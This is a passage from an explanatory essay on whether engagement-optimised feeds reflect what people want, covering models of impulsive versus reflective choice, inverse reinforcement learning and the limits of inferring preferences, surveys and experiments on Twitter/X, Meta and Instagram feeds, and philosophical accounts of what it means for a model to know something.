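The cookery feed is worth seven times as much to him as the first quarrel feed, but session lengths don't show this. The two feeds have the same values of p and q, but swapped, and swapping them doesn't change the distribution of session lengths, so even a million recorded sessions would not be enough to tell the feeds apart.

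The quarrel feeds also illustrate one of the paper's main results: if a company can change only moreishness, engagement is highest at exactly the setting where the user gains nothing. The company sees sessions lengthen from five items to six, makes the feed slightly more moreish again, and loses the user altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the user's departure to going cold turkey, and note that people who announce they are deleting an account are often the heaviest users.

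Moreishness isn't always bad for the user, because content that appeals to impulse may also be more enjoyable on reflection. Suppose that v = 3 + 2p and q stays at 0.5. Net value then rises from 4 at p = 0 to 5 at p = 0.5, and engagement rises with it. Beyond p = 0.5, engagement keeps rising but net value falls. Engagement peaks at a p of about 0.88, where sessions last nine or ten items and net value is again zero.

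Kleinberg and colleagues prove that engagement and net value can favour different content for only two reasons. The most engaging content may be more moreish than the content with the highest net value, or it may hold the reflective system's interest for longer while giving less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. The second can happen even without an impulsive system.

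They also prove a result in favour of engagement. If p never exceeds some small number a, and the value of every item lies within b of a typical value v₀, then optimising for engagement costs the user at most

2b × (session length on the best feed) + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a).

With a = 0.05, b = 0.1, v₀ = 3 and best sessions of four items, the loss is at most about 0.96, compared with a net value of around 8. So "engagement is a bad proxy" is too strong as a general claim. How good a proxy it is depends on what content the company has available, and the company can't learn that from engagement.

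### Telling the feeds apart

A little information from outside the sessions would help the company a lot in this model. Suppose it asks people after a session how satisfied they are, and the answers track net value. On the cookery feed, satisfaction keeps rising with session length, and someone who has watched ten items is on average 14.5 ahead. On the first quarrel feed, satisfaction barely rises, peaks at about three items and then falls, and someone who has watched ten is on average 1.5 behind. With a modest number of answers, the company could tell apart two feeds that it could not distinguish from a million session lengths. It could also ask people how long they had meant to stay. The gap between intended and actual session length is p/(1 − p), or 1 item for cookery and 3 for quarrels.

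Whether people return to a feed is also evidence of what they want. As a feed becomes harder to stop using, people with better things to do stop opening it, while those who remain stay longer. A company that measures only session length sees an improvement, but it may notice the problem if it also counts active users.

Design changes can serve as experiments too. A reminder to take a break hands the decision back to the reflective system, so if many people leave at the reminder, the content before it was probably moreish. Autoplay has the opposite effect. If switching it on lengthens viewing of celebrity gossip far more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably the more moreish of the two. Showing more thumbnails also makes it more likely that something on the screen will trigger the impulsive system. If each thumbnail has a 10 percent chance of doing so, a screen of ten has a 65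 percent chance that at least one will. Trials that measure engagement therefore tend to favour more choices than are good for the user, although Kleinberg and colleagues construct a case in which the reverse happens. All these inferences depend on the designer's prior assumptions about how a reminder or an autoplay button affects people, and the researchers concede that these assumptions do not come from the data.

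Kleinberg and Mullainathan suggest comparing different kinds of behaviour. People click more or less automatically, but reading an article to the end or writing a comment takes more deliberation. Predictions of behaviour are least likely to match people's preferences when content does well on clicks but badly on deliberate acts. Giving more weight to deliberate acts would reduce the bias but not remove it, because even these acts are partly automatic. The more plentiful data are also worse evidence of what people want. According to *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), behavioural signals disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions, especially where there are very many signals.

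A company may be able to serve its users better without measuring their satisfaction. Besbes and Kanoria (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, analyse a platform that learns about its users from their choices over time. Optimising for engagement can leave those users much worse off. A policy that mixes popular items with riskier ones, which a given user may love or dislike, serves them much better, and if the platform is patient enough, it comes close to the best possible result on both engagement and utility. The policy needs no data on utility, but its designers had to assume how utility and choice are related.

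Users can also influence the algorithm. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) studies a variant in which a user's reflective system decides whether to engage with an item and her impulsive system determines for how long. It examines how far ahead she must look to train the algorithm to serve her interests. This leaves the work of inferring wants from behaviour to the user, the person least equipped to do it.

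### From acts back to rewards

Kleinberg and colleagues assume the structure of the user's mind and try to recover a few numbers. Computer scientists call the more general problem inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for the reward that would explain it. Researchers want the reward as well as a copy of the behaviour partly because the reward can carry over to new situations. According to the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), engineers have used inferred rewards to guide self-driving cars through surroundings that were not in the demonstrations.

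Some ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each doesn't change a person's choices. Observation can reduce other ambiguities. If a person always chooses what is best for him, watching him in enough different environments will narrow down what he wants. The survey cites a proof that when the environments differ enough, an inferred reward will transfer to new ones even if the observer hasn't identified it completely.

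Nobody always chooses what is best for him, so the common methods assume that people choose well apart from random noise. The probability of choosing an option is then proportional to exp(α × value), where a high α means few mistakes. If a man picks the quarrel over the knife-sharpening lesson 73 times in 100, α times the difference in value is 1. The difference could be 1 with α at 1, or 0.5 with α at 2, so his choices alone can't show whether he has a strong preference and errs often or a mild one and errs rarely. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore treats a person who is more random than expected as someone with a rescaled reward. Its method also covers people who are slightly mistaken about their own objective, for whom the inferred reward transfers about as well as their own behaviour would.

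The midnight viewer watches the clips of quarrels most nights, so he is more than slightly mistaken in this sense. A formula that assumes serious mistakes are rare can account for this only by rating the clips above sleep.

### Any behaviour fits any want

Suppose we stop assuming that the man's errors are random noise and try to infer them along with his wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this fails unless we make another assumption instead. They describe a person by a reward R, which assigns a number to each act in each situation, and a decision procedure p, which turns a reward into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and bias. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour π and looks for pairs (p, R) that satisfy p(R) = π.

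For every behaviour π and every reward R, some decision procedure produces π from R. One such procedure ignores R and always produces π. The table lists five pairs of a reward and a procedure, each of which predicts the midnight viewer's behaviour perfectly.

| What he wants | How he decides |
|---|---|
| Whatever he in fact does at each moment, and nothing else | He takes the act with the highest immediate reward |
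| Anything except what he in fact does | He takes the act with the lowest immediate reward |
| Nothing | He runs through a fixed routine |
| Sleep more than clips | He plans sensibly but gives in when the phone is in his hand |
| Clips more than sleep, with every other want reversed too | He reverses all his wants, then decides as in the row above |

Most people would accept only the fourth, but no further observation can favour it, because the theorem assumes the observer can perfectly predict what the man would do in every situation, including ones that never arise. This makes the problem worse than the older ambiguities, which could be resolved by observing behaviour in more environments. The problem also has practical consequences. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result showing that, whatever a helper does, it is at least half as harmful as the worst possible helper under some reward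 compatible with the evidence.

Scientists often face this difficulty, and they usually choose the simpler hypothesis. When points lie on a straight line, for example, infinitely many other curves also pass through them, but we draw the line. The paper's more surprising result is that simplicity doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Running any pair that fits will produce the man's behaviour, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The first three rows of the table add only a line or two of code to a description of that behaviour, so they are among the simplest pairs that fit. The fifth row is the fourth with two minus signs added, one in front of the reward and one in the procedure, so the two are about equally complex, and preferring the simpler pair doesn't distinguish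 a person's wants from their exact opposites.

The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, one in which operations like reversing a sign are short. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is a single symbol, but they would first have to know what that pair was. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the strength of every bias, down to why an irrelevant number sways people's offers for chocolate more than their offers for wine. Even if this conjecture is false, the problem of the opposite reward remains.

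People work out one another's wants all day. A woman who sees her colleague search his pockets in front of a locked door knows that he wants his keys, and doesn't consider whether he is trying to avoid them and failing. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people can do this. Their explanation is that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that nobody could have learned these from observed behaviour alone. The theorem shows that the woman relied on such assumptions, which doesn't make her judgment doubtful but does mean that a machine would need to be given similar ones to reach it.

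### Assuming how people go wrong

Two years before the theorem, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) showed how such assumptions can help infer the preferences of people like the smoker who wishes he could quit. The paper includes particular kinds of error in its model of how people decide, then estimates the errors and the preferences together.

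One of these errors is false belief. Another is a tendency to overvalue whatever is close at hand, which psychologists call hyperbolic discounting. In a common version, a person divides the value of an outcome by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is the strength of the tendency. Suppose the midnight viewer's clips are worth 2.5 and begin at midnight, a good night's rest is worth 10 and he feels the benefit at seven, and k is 1 with delays in hours. At ten in the evening the clips count for 2.5/3, or 0.83, and the rest for 10/10, or 1, so he sets the lock on his phone. At midnight the clips count for 2.5 and the rest for 10/8, or 1.25, so he looks up how to disable it. One stable set of values explains both acts. (The numbers are again invented.)

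Evans and his co-authors tested whether a model could infer what people want from their routes through a small grid town with doughnut shops and a vegetarian café. Alice sets off for the café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the shop and reaches the café. Beth's detour makes little sense unless she prefers the café and expects the doughnuts to tempt her. In one test, the same person ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the long route. A model that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the detour as noise. Their model, which did allow for it, gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 percent agreed.

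This is a fairly weak proof of principle. A probability of 0.59 is not far from even, and the margin of error on the human figure, 7 points either way, includes an even split. The diner was also hypothetical, so the experiment could only test whether the model agreed with human judges, who by Armstrong and Mindermann's argument were relying on assumptions of their own. When other participants saw a single trip and knew nothing about the person, they more often suggested that she hadn't known a nearer shop was open, or that she liked one branch better, than that she had given in to temptation. The model ranked these explanations similarly. The experiment does establish that a rare act can carry more information than a frequent one, if the observer has the right theory of error. The midnight viewer's phone lock is comparable to the diner's detour, so a log that includes it contains much better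 evidence about whether he wants to sleep than a log of clips.

A wrong theory of how people err can be hard to detect because it may still fit the data well. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) considers simulated drivers who cross patches of ice because their attention is limited. An analyst who assumes unlimited attention can often find a reward that reproduces the same driving, such as one with a bonus for visiting ice. In the terms of *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), the reward inferred under a mistaken model of behaviour is still well defined, but it needn't be the person's own.

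Missing data can cause the same problem. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a doctor's decision may look poor in the records only because the records omit something she saw. Their method calculates the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make her actions look optimal. Brown's interrupting spouse is one such missing observation. People's behaviour also changes as they learn what they like, but most work that models human error assumes that behaviour follows a fixed pattern, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes.

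### What is impossible and what is only hard

We can't work out what a person wants from their behaviour without assuming something about how wants lead to acts. More behavioural data and better predictions don't remove the need for that assumption. Neither does a general preference for simple explanations, because, at least on any reasonable measure of simplicity, it doesn't favour a want over its opposite.

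Asking people what they want does not get around the theorem, because their answers are also behaviour. A sceptic could say that the midnight viewer loves being tired and always says the opposite. His morning complaint is evidence that he wants sleep only if we assume that people mostly mean what they say. Few would reject that assumption outright, but it is the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann call normative.

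Looking inside the person has a similar limit. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, a poker player with a very strong hand, who decides to match Bob's bet. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and think, from his confidence, that he holds the one hand that beats hers. Exactly opposite rewards would then lead to the same act. Anyone who could read her reasoning as a computer program would see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But they would first have to know that the part of the program labelled "cards" really is about cards, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled at all.

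The problem becomes hard rather than impossible if we assume that people usually pursue what they want, go wrong in certain known ways and answer questions more or less honestly. We can then rule out the absurd pairs and use data to narrow down the rest. But the assumptions have to be precise. Psychologists can say that people act more on impulse when tired or hurried, but an algorithm needs a figure for how much more, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan say that such quantitative models are mostly lacking. Someone also has to decide which of a person's acts are mistakes. People widely agree about the Doritos and the cigarettes, but they may not agree about an hour of quarrels after midnight, so two companies with the same log and equally good statistics could reach opposite conclusions about what that person wants.

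Partial answers are still useful. People click on the top search result partly because it is at the top. Engineers learned this from eye-tracking studies and improved their rankings by correcting for it, though they knew little else about what the searchers had in mind. Someone stocking a pantry could confidently replace the fruit and treat the empty Doritos bags as evidence for two different wants. Similarly, a company could be certain that the midnight viewer will watch the next quarrel but remain unsure whether he wants it.

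## How far does what holds people's attention differ from what they say they want?

Viewing logs can't show whether people want what they watch, but researchers have other evidence. They have asked people about the posts an algorithm picked for them, measured how much less time people spend on apps when they can lock themselves out, and offered them money to leave. These studies don't give a single figure for the gap between what holds people's attention and what they say they want. The gap is close to zero for the average tweet and larger for political tweets. By one estimate, people would spend nearly a third less time on social media if they had perfect self-control.

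### What the algorithm added

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, surveyed 806 American Twitter users about their own feeds in February 2023. A browser extension covered each person's page while it collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked several questions about each tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

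The newest tweets are a useful comparison because people choose whom to follow. Someone's feed may be full of angry tweets because they follow angry people, but that can't explain why the ten tweets the algorithm picked are angrier than the ten newest.

The table gives the differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much scores vary. The last column roughly estimates how often a random tweet from the algorithm's ten would score higher than a random one from the newest ten, assuming scores follow a bell curve. If there were no difference, the figure would be 50 in 100.

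| Measure | Algorithm's tweets compared with newest | Algorithm's tweet scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Reader wants tweets like it (all tweets) | +0.06 SD | 52 in 100 |
| Reader wants tweets like it (political tweets) | −0.18 SD | 45 in 100 |
| Author is angry (all tweets) | +0.47 SD | 63 in 100 |
| Author is angry (political tweets) | +0.75 SD | 70 in 100 |
| Author is hostile to the other political side | +0.24 SD | 57 in 100 |
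| Reader feels happy | +0.12 SD | 53 in 100 |

The first row counts against the harshest criticism of engagement, because people said they wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the newest ones. But the improvement is very small for a system that makes people use the site more. Twitter's internal trials found that the algorithm increased time spent on the site, and outside researchers have since confirmed an effect on engagement. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023, and those who switched to the algorithm engaged more. Nearly 5,000 Americans took part, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026).

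Readers wanted the political tweets chosen by the algorithm less than they wanted the newest political tweets. Of the algorithm's choices, 62 percent expressed anger, compared with 52 percent of the newest ones. The algorithm also left readers feeling more of every emotion the survey covered, including anger and happiness. Milli and colleagues had expected it to leave people happier and less angry, since companies test their feeds for whether users come back.

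The sample was younger than Twitter's users overall and leaned further towards the Democrats. People who have rated twenty tweets in a row may also stop thinking about their answers. The algorithm has some influence even on the newest tweets, because people tend to follow accounts that the feed has shown them. That would make the two sets more alike and the measured differences too small.

### Values and replies

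A person's basic values are more settled than her answer about one tweet, which may depend on her mood. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared feeds with these values. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, and measured how much each cared about nineteen basic values, such as tradition, achievement and caring for others. They used a language model to label the values that posts expressed, then worked out which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the algorithmic "For You" feed.

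They measured the match between a person's values and a set of posts as a rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if the posts favour the nineteen values in the person's own order of importance, −1 if they do so in the reverse order, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Match with people's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they follow | about 0.30 | about 0.30 |
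| Posts the algorithm favours | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| The same, in a second sample | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| What people think the algorithm favours | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Posts they like | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they repost | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they reply to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People follow accounts that broadly share their values. From those accounts, the algorithm tended to promote the posts that fitted their values less well, but the tendency was weak, with an average correlation of −0.150 across both parties. When ranking only nineteen values, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance in one person, so the result describes the average over hundreds of users and is weak evidence about any one feed. For Republicans, even the average is close to zero, and it changed sign in the second sample.

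Replies are a likely cause. People like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to posts that annoy them, and X's formula has given a predicted reply much more weight than a predicted like. A Democrat who argues with a post may therefore see more posts of the same kind, and argue with those too. Stanford HAI's own news item about the research, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), overstates this by describing users as more likely to engage with content they disagree with. That doesn't fit the figures for likes and reposts, and replies made up only 6.8 percent of engagement.

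The evidence about replies is also thin. Epstein and colleagues recorded 961 acts of engagement by 149 people, which implies only about 65 replies. The study was observational, so it can't show that replying caused the mismatch, and the researchers call for an experiment that could. Epstein told 404 Media that X may carry more right-wing content, or Democrats may engage more with posts they disagree with (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026).

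Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gave this some support. He confirmed that the algorithm once favoured replies, and said the company knew that angry replies were bringing people more of the posts that angered them. He also said that X changed the formula in July 2026 to favour replies to friends, and that this cut such posts to about a tenth of their previous level, though nobody outside the company has checked this.

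People may also want to see posts that conflict with their values. A woman who values tolerance may want to know what intolerant politicians are saying, and may argue with them because she values it. Her reply would count as a mismatch even if she fully stood by it. Milli and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people whether they wanted such tweets, and for political tweets the answers point in the same direction as Epstein's correlations.

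### Enjoyable and not worth the time

Neither project measured whether people thought, after reading something, that it had been worth their time. To find out, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built two recommenders in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They first showed 898 people 52 posts about news articles, and asked how much they would "actually" want to read each article and how much they would "ideally" want to. They trained one set of models to predict the first answer and another to predict the second. Then 6,488 new people reacted to 42 of the posts and received a recommendation for one of the other ten articles. Depending on their group, they got the article the models predicted they would most "actually" want, the one they would most "ideally" want, or a random one. The "ideal" recommender was more likely to suggest personal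 finance tips, while the "actual" one was more likely to suggest a story about a paternity scandal.

The main comparison covered 2,504 people for whom the two recommenders would have chosen different articles. Of those who received the "actual" recommendation, 52 percent chose to read it, compared with 40 percent for the "ideal" one. Everyone then had to read the article they were given, so that the ratings would not come only from people who had wanted to read it. On a seven-point scale, people enjoyed the "actual" article more (4.02 versus 3.52), but the "ideal" article left them feeling better off (3.91 versus 3.20), and they considered it a better use of their time (4.26 versus 3.87). They were also slightly more inclined to use the "ideal" service again (3.48 versus 3.30).

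People enjoyed the tempting article, so it was closer to a guilty pleasure than to something they wanted without liking. A company that measured enjoyment as well as clicks would still have chosen the scandal article. Both recommenders learned from what people said. The participants could report their own temptations quite well when the researchers asked, so what looks like a gap between words and deeds can also appear between two answers from the same person.

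If the three groups were about equal in size, the two recommenders picked the same article for roughly two people in five. For those people, at least on this occasion, what holds their attention didn't conflict with what they say they want.

However, the setting was artificial. Each person received only one article from an imaginary service, and a month of worthy articles might have driven people away. The word "ideally" also encourages respectable answers, and someone who has just read about saving for retirement may feel she ought to say it helped her.

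Chatbots offer a test of whether people can come to want something more while enjoying it less. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a language model behaved like a companion seeking a relationship, and randomly assigned people to different versions. Over a month of regular conversations, people found the chatbot less appealing, but those with companion-like versions showed growing signs of attachment. This resembles the split between wanting and liking that Berridge and Robinson found in rats. The evidence is weaker, because the study relied largely on self-reports, and because it can be normal to grow attached to a friend whose jokes no longer amuse you.

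Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed twenty Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. When the participants built a feed for an imaginary person, they chose more reliable sources and found the result more satisfying than a feed built for engagement. The researchers used an imaginary person so that participants would feel less pressure to look good, though people may be stricter about what others should read than about what they read themselves. The researchers excluded four people who showed no gap between what they wanted and what they engaged with, so the interviews describe what the conflict is like for people who have it but can't show how common it is.

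### Locks and prices

Because answering a survey costs nothing, economists have looked for people who will give something up in order to watch less.

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied about 2,000 American volunteers with Android phones. They gave a randomly chosen group an app for setting daily limits on other apps, with changes taking effect the next day. Over twelve weeks, people who could set limits spent 22 minutes a day less, about 16 percent, on social media, video and web browsing than those who could not. Someone who always did what they thought best would have little use for the app, because they could simply stop. Nobody was paid to set limits, so the limits were also choices, but a log of viewing doesn't record them.

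Another randomly chosen group earned money for cutting down over three weeks. Their use fell by almost an hour a day and stayed lower after the payments ended, which suggests that people use these apps partly out of habit. The economists fitted a model of habit and temptation to all these results and estimated that self-control problems account for 31 percent of social media use.

This is probably the best single figure for the gap in time spent. Defenders of engagement can fairly cite it too, because it implies that people would keep more than two-thirds of the time they spend even with perfect self-control. The figure depends on the model's assumption that the plan a person makes in advance is his real preference and the later lapse is a mistake. It is also an average, so it could include people with no regrets as well as people like the midnight viewer.

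Other people's choices can make what holds people's attention differ from what they want, even when nobody is tempted. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. If everyone else stayed, the average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. Economists using the usual method would conclude that students value both apps highly. The researchers then asked about a plan in which most students at their university would leave at the same time. On average, users were willing to pay $28 for this to happen with TikTok and $10 with Instagram.

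A student who opens TikTok after dinner because her friends will be talking about it tomorrow may have perfect self-control. Using the app is her best choice as long as her friends use it, even though she would prefer that nobody did. That preference doesn't appear in her viewing record, which contains only choices she made while other people were using the app. The researchers attached real stakes to their questions, which makes the students' answers more credible. But the results are averages, and some students would have lost something they valued if everyone had left.

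### Ranking by what people say

If people can say what they want, a company could ask them and rank posts by their answers. Milli and colleagues tried this on a small scale. They took the twenty or so tweets each person had judged, scored them 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten with the highest scores. The resulting feeds contained less anger, partisanship and political hostility than the algorithm's.

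Most of the improvement, however, came from showing readers fewer tweets from their political opponents. The new feeds had less hostility towards the reader's own party, but about as much towards the opponents as before. Compared with the algorithm's feeds, they did not significantly change how readers felt about either side. Other researchers had found that ranking Facebook posts by stated preference showed people less from their own racial or religious group. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's political side may be partly deliberate, whereas favouring one's race or religion may be more automatic. If so, giving people time to reflect would reduce racial and religious bias but leave political bias in place.

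Many tweets had the same score, and when the researchers broke these ties in favour of the less hostile tweet instead of at random, hostility fell sharply without any increase in tweets from the reader's own side. That choice reflects the researchers' view of what is good for public debate. The readers had not asked for it, but it did not override any of their answers.

This was only a partial test of ranking by stated preference. The algorithm had chosen about half the tweets, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to pick. The researchers also had everyone's answers, whereas a platform would have to predict them for posts nobody has rated.

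The survey of Facebook Reels viewers described earlier shows how well a company can make such predictions. Meta's engineers report that viewers confirmed 48.3 percent of the matches marked by the earlier rules of thumb, and that accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were correct, rose from 59.5 to 71.5 percent. Social Media Today reported that the alignment of Meta's recommendations with users' true interests had risen from 48.3 percent to more than 70 percent, but the first figure is the share of matches confirmed and the second appears to be accuracy. Neither figure is the share of a person's feed that she wants to see.

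Meta also gives the share of matching videos that each method found, which rose from 45.4 to 66.1 percent. Together, these percentages imply that viewers said about 393 of every 1,000 rated videos matched their interests. The other counts follow from that figure, apart from small rounding differences.

| Per 1,000 rated videos | Earlier rules of thumb | Model trained on surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as matching, and the viewer agreed | 178 | 260 |
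| Marked as matching, and the viewer disagreed | 191 | 151 |
| Matching, but not marked | 215 | 133 |
| Correct verdicts | 594 | 716 |

Always guessing that a video did not match the viewer's interests would have been correct about 60.7% of the time, slightly more often than the earlier rules. The survey-trained model is clearly better than both, but it is still wrong more than a quarter of the time, and more than a third of the videos it labels as matches are not.

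Meta then tested the model in live ranking trials with more than ten million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ones fell by 6.84 percent, and total engagement rose by 5.2 percent. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) reports that a similar survey-based adjustment on a social media platform also increased engagement and retention, and reduced exposure to low-quality content. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment in which moving hostile posts down Twitter feeds did not reduce liking and sharing. These results suggest that a platform can bring a feed somewhat closer to what people say they want without losing their attention.

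These results are hard to reconcile with Khambatta's finding that people were less likely to click on what they ideally wanted to read. One explanation is that Meta asked a different question. If its survey asked the midnight viewer how well the quarrel matched his interests, he could truthfully give it five out of five because he is interested in quarrels, even if he wished he were asleep. Companies also have little reason to publish trials in which a survey drove users away, so the published results may make the combination look easier than it is.

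### Giving people the controls

Users can also correct a feed directly, with buttons such as Meta's "Show More" and "Show Less". Meta mentions cases in which people like a post and then ask to see less of that kind. They may have clicked "like" to be polite to a friend, or they may have enjoyed the post and had enough.

A button like this applies to one post at a time. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) let people state more general aims. A language model scored each post in a person's Twitter feed from 0 to 6 on each of nineteen values, the same set that Epstein and colleagues used, and the person set a weight for each value. In a simple version of the method, if a woman gives caring a weight of 2 and novelty a weight of −1, a post that scores 4 on caring and 1 on novelty would get 2 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 7 points. A post that scores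 0 on caring and 5 on novelty would get −5 and drop down the feed.

The researchers ran two experiments, with 141 and 250 people. In the first, they took the weights from a questionnaire. In the second, people adjusted the weights themselves and watched their feeds change. Participants then saw the re-ranked feed beside the original and tried to say which was which. They could generally tell, though it became harder as the number of values grew.

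Across 228 feeds, the new order was almost unrelated to the old one, with an average Kendall's τ of 0.06 (1 means identical orders and −1 means opposite ones). A post that ranked above another in the engagement feed had only about a 53 percent chance of still ranking above it in the new feed. A feed can therefore be very different when people choose its principles, but this doesn't show that they would be happier with it. The experiments tested whether people recognised their values in a feed, not whether they would want to read it every day.

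Instagram now offers the public a simpler control called "Your Algorithm", which shows users a list of topics and lets them say which they want more or less of. The company first tested it on Reels in October 2025, then added it to the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*). Instagram draws up the first list from the person's activity in the app. The midnight viewer would probably find street fights on his list and could remove them the next morning. But Instagram would have no reason to list an interest he wants to develop but has never acted on. He also can't use a list of topics to say that he is content to watch quarrels on a Saturday afternoon but wants none after eleven at night.

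How much such controls help depends on whether people use them and whether the system responds. Milli and colleagues cite studies in which users often struggled to get the recommendations they said they wanted, even when they had controls. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds built on stated values might also become echo chambers in which people see only what they already believe in, which he called "a very scary and dark reality". He suspects, though he has no data, that many people also value seeing a range of views.

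### What heavy users say, and how they were asked

Some people say they prefer what the algorithm gives them. In 2026, YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reported that 46 percent of Americans prefer chronological feeds and 26 percent prefer algorithmic ones. But among the heaviest users, 44 percent prefer algorithmic feeds and 38 percent prefer chronological ones. The survey asked people directly instead of inferring their preferences from clicks, which can mislead. The heaviest users also have the most experience of these feeds.

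Heavy users may prefer algorithmic feeds for several reasons. Some people may use social media more because the algorithm suits them. The algorithm also has more data on people who use it for hours a day, so it may give them better recommendations. Or heavy users may have grown used to what they see, in which case the feed helped create the preference that the poll recorded. A single poll can't separate these explanations. Researchers would have to assign feeds at random and ask people at intervals which kind they preferred.

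What people say they want also depends on how they are asked. Americans favour chronological order by a wide margin when the poll asks about feeds in general, but the people in Milli's sample slightly favoured the algorithm's tweets when they judged them individually without knowing which feed they came from. The two surveys covered different people in different years, but the wording could easily account for much of the difference. "Algorithm" has become an unpopular word, and a person who says she dislikes algorithmic feeds may be thinking of the worst things she has seen on one. A company that trusted the general answer would switch its algorithm off, while one that trusted the answers about individual tweets would keep it and show people less politics.

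## When does accurate prediction count as knowledge?

Suppose that at midnight a feed's model gives a 90 percent probability that the man with the car park quarrels will watch the next one, and that over many nights such figures prove right. It is natural to say that the model knows him, but this could mean at least three things:

- It knows that he will watch the next clip.
- It knows that he wants to watch it.
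- It knows that he would endorse wanting to watch it.

A phone can play a clip while its owner dozes and wants nothing. He can also want the clip and wish he didn't. The app's log can confirm only that the clip played. Concluding that he wanted it also requires an assumption about how wants lead to acts, and most of the evidence that he was content to want it lies outside the app.

Knowledge of an audience also differs from knowledge of its members. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 viewers a 70 percent chance of watching a quarrel, and 700 of them watch. The forecast was right about the audience. But perhaps those 700 watch every quarrel they see and the other 300 never do. In that case the model can't tell one viewer from another, and a simple head count could have produced the same figure. Or perhaps every viewer watches on seven nights out of ten, in no particular pattern, so 70 percent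 is all there is to know about anyone's next night. One evening's total can't separate the two cases, but a few weeks of individual records would. An advertiser may need only the total, but people who say that an app knows what they want are making a claim about individuals.

### Five accounts of knowledge

Philosophers have mostly studied knowledge that something is the case, such as knowing that Berlin is the capital of Germany. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) turned five accounts of this kind of knowledge into conditions that a language model could meet or fail. They also asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, how much they agreed with each account. In the table, "agreed" means a score of 4 or 5 out of 5, and "disagreed" means a score of 1 or 2.

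| Account, and the philosopher they credit | A model knows a claim if | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief (Sartwell) | the claim is true, and the model is confident of it, of all that follows from it, and of nothing that contradicts it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified belief (Nozick) | the claim is true, and the model is confident of it and can supply a reason | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
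| Knowledge as basic (Williamson) | the claim is in the model's store of knowledge, which nobody can analyse into simpler parts | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue (Zagzebski) | the claim is true, and the model is confident of it only because it aims at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Predictive success (Austin) | the model is confident of the claim, and the relevant things that follow from it are probably true as well | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

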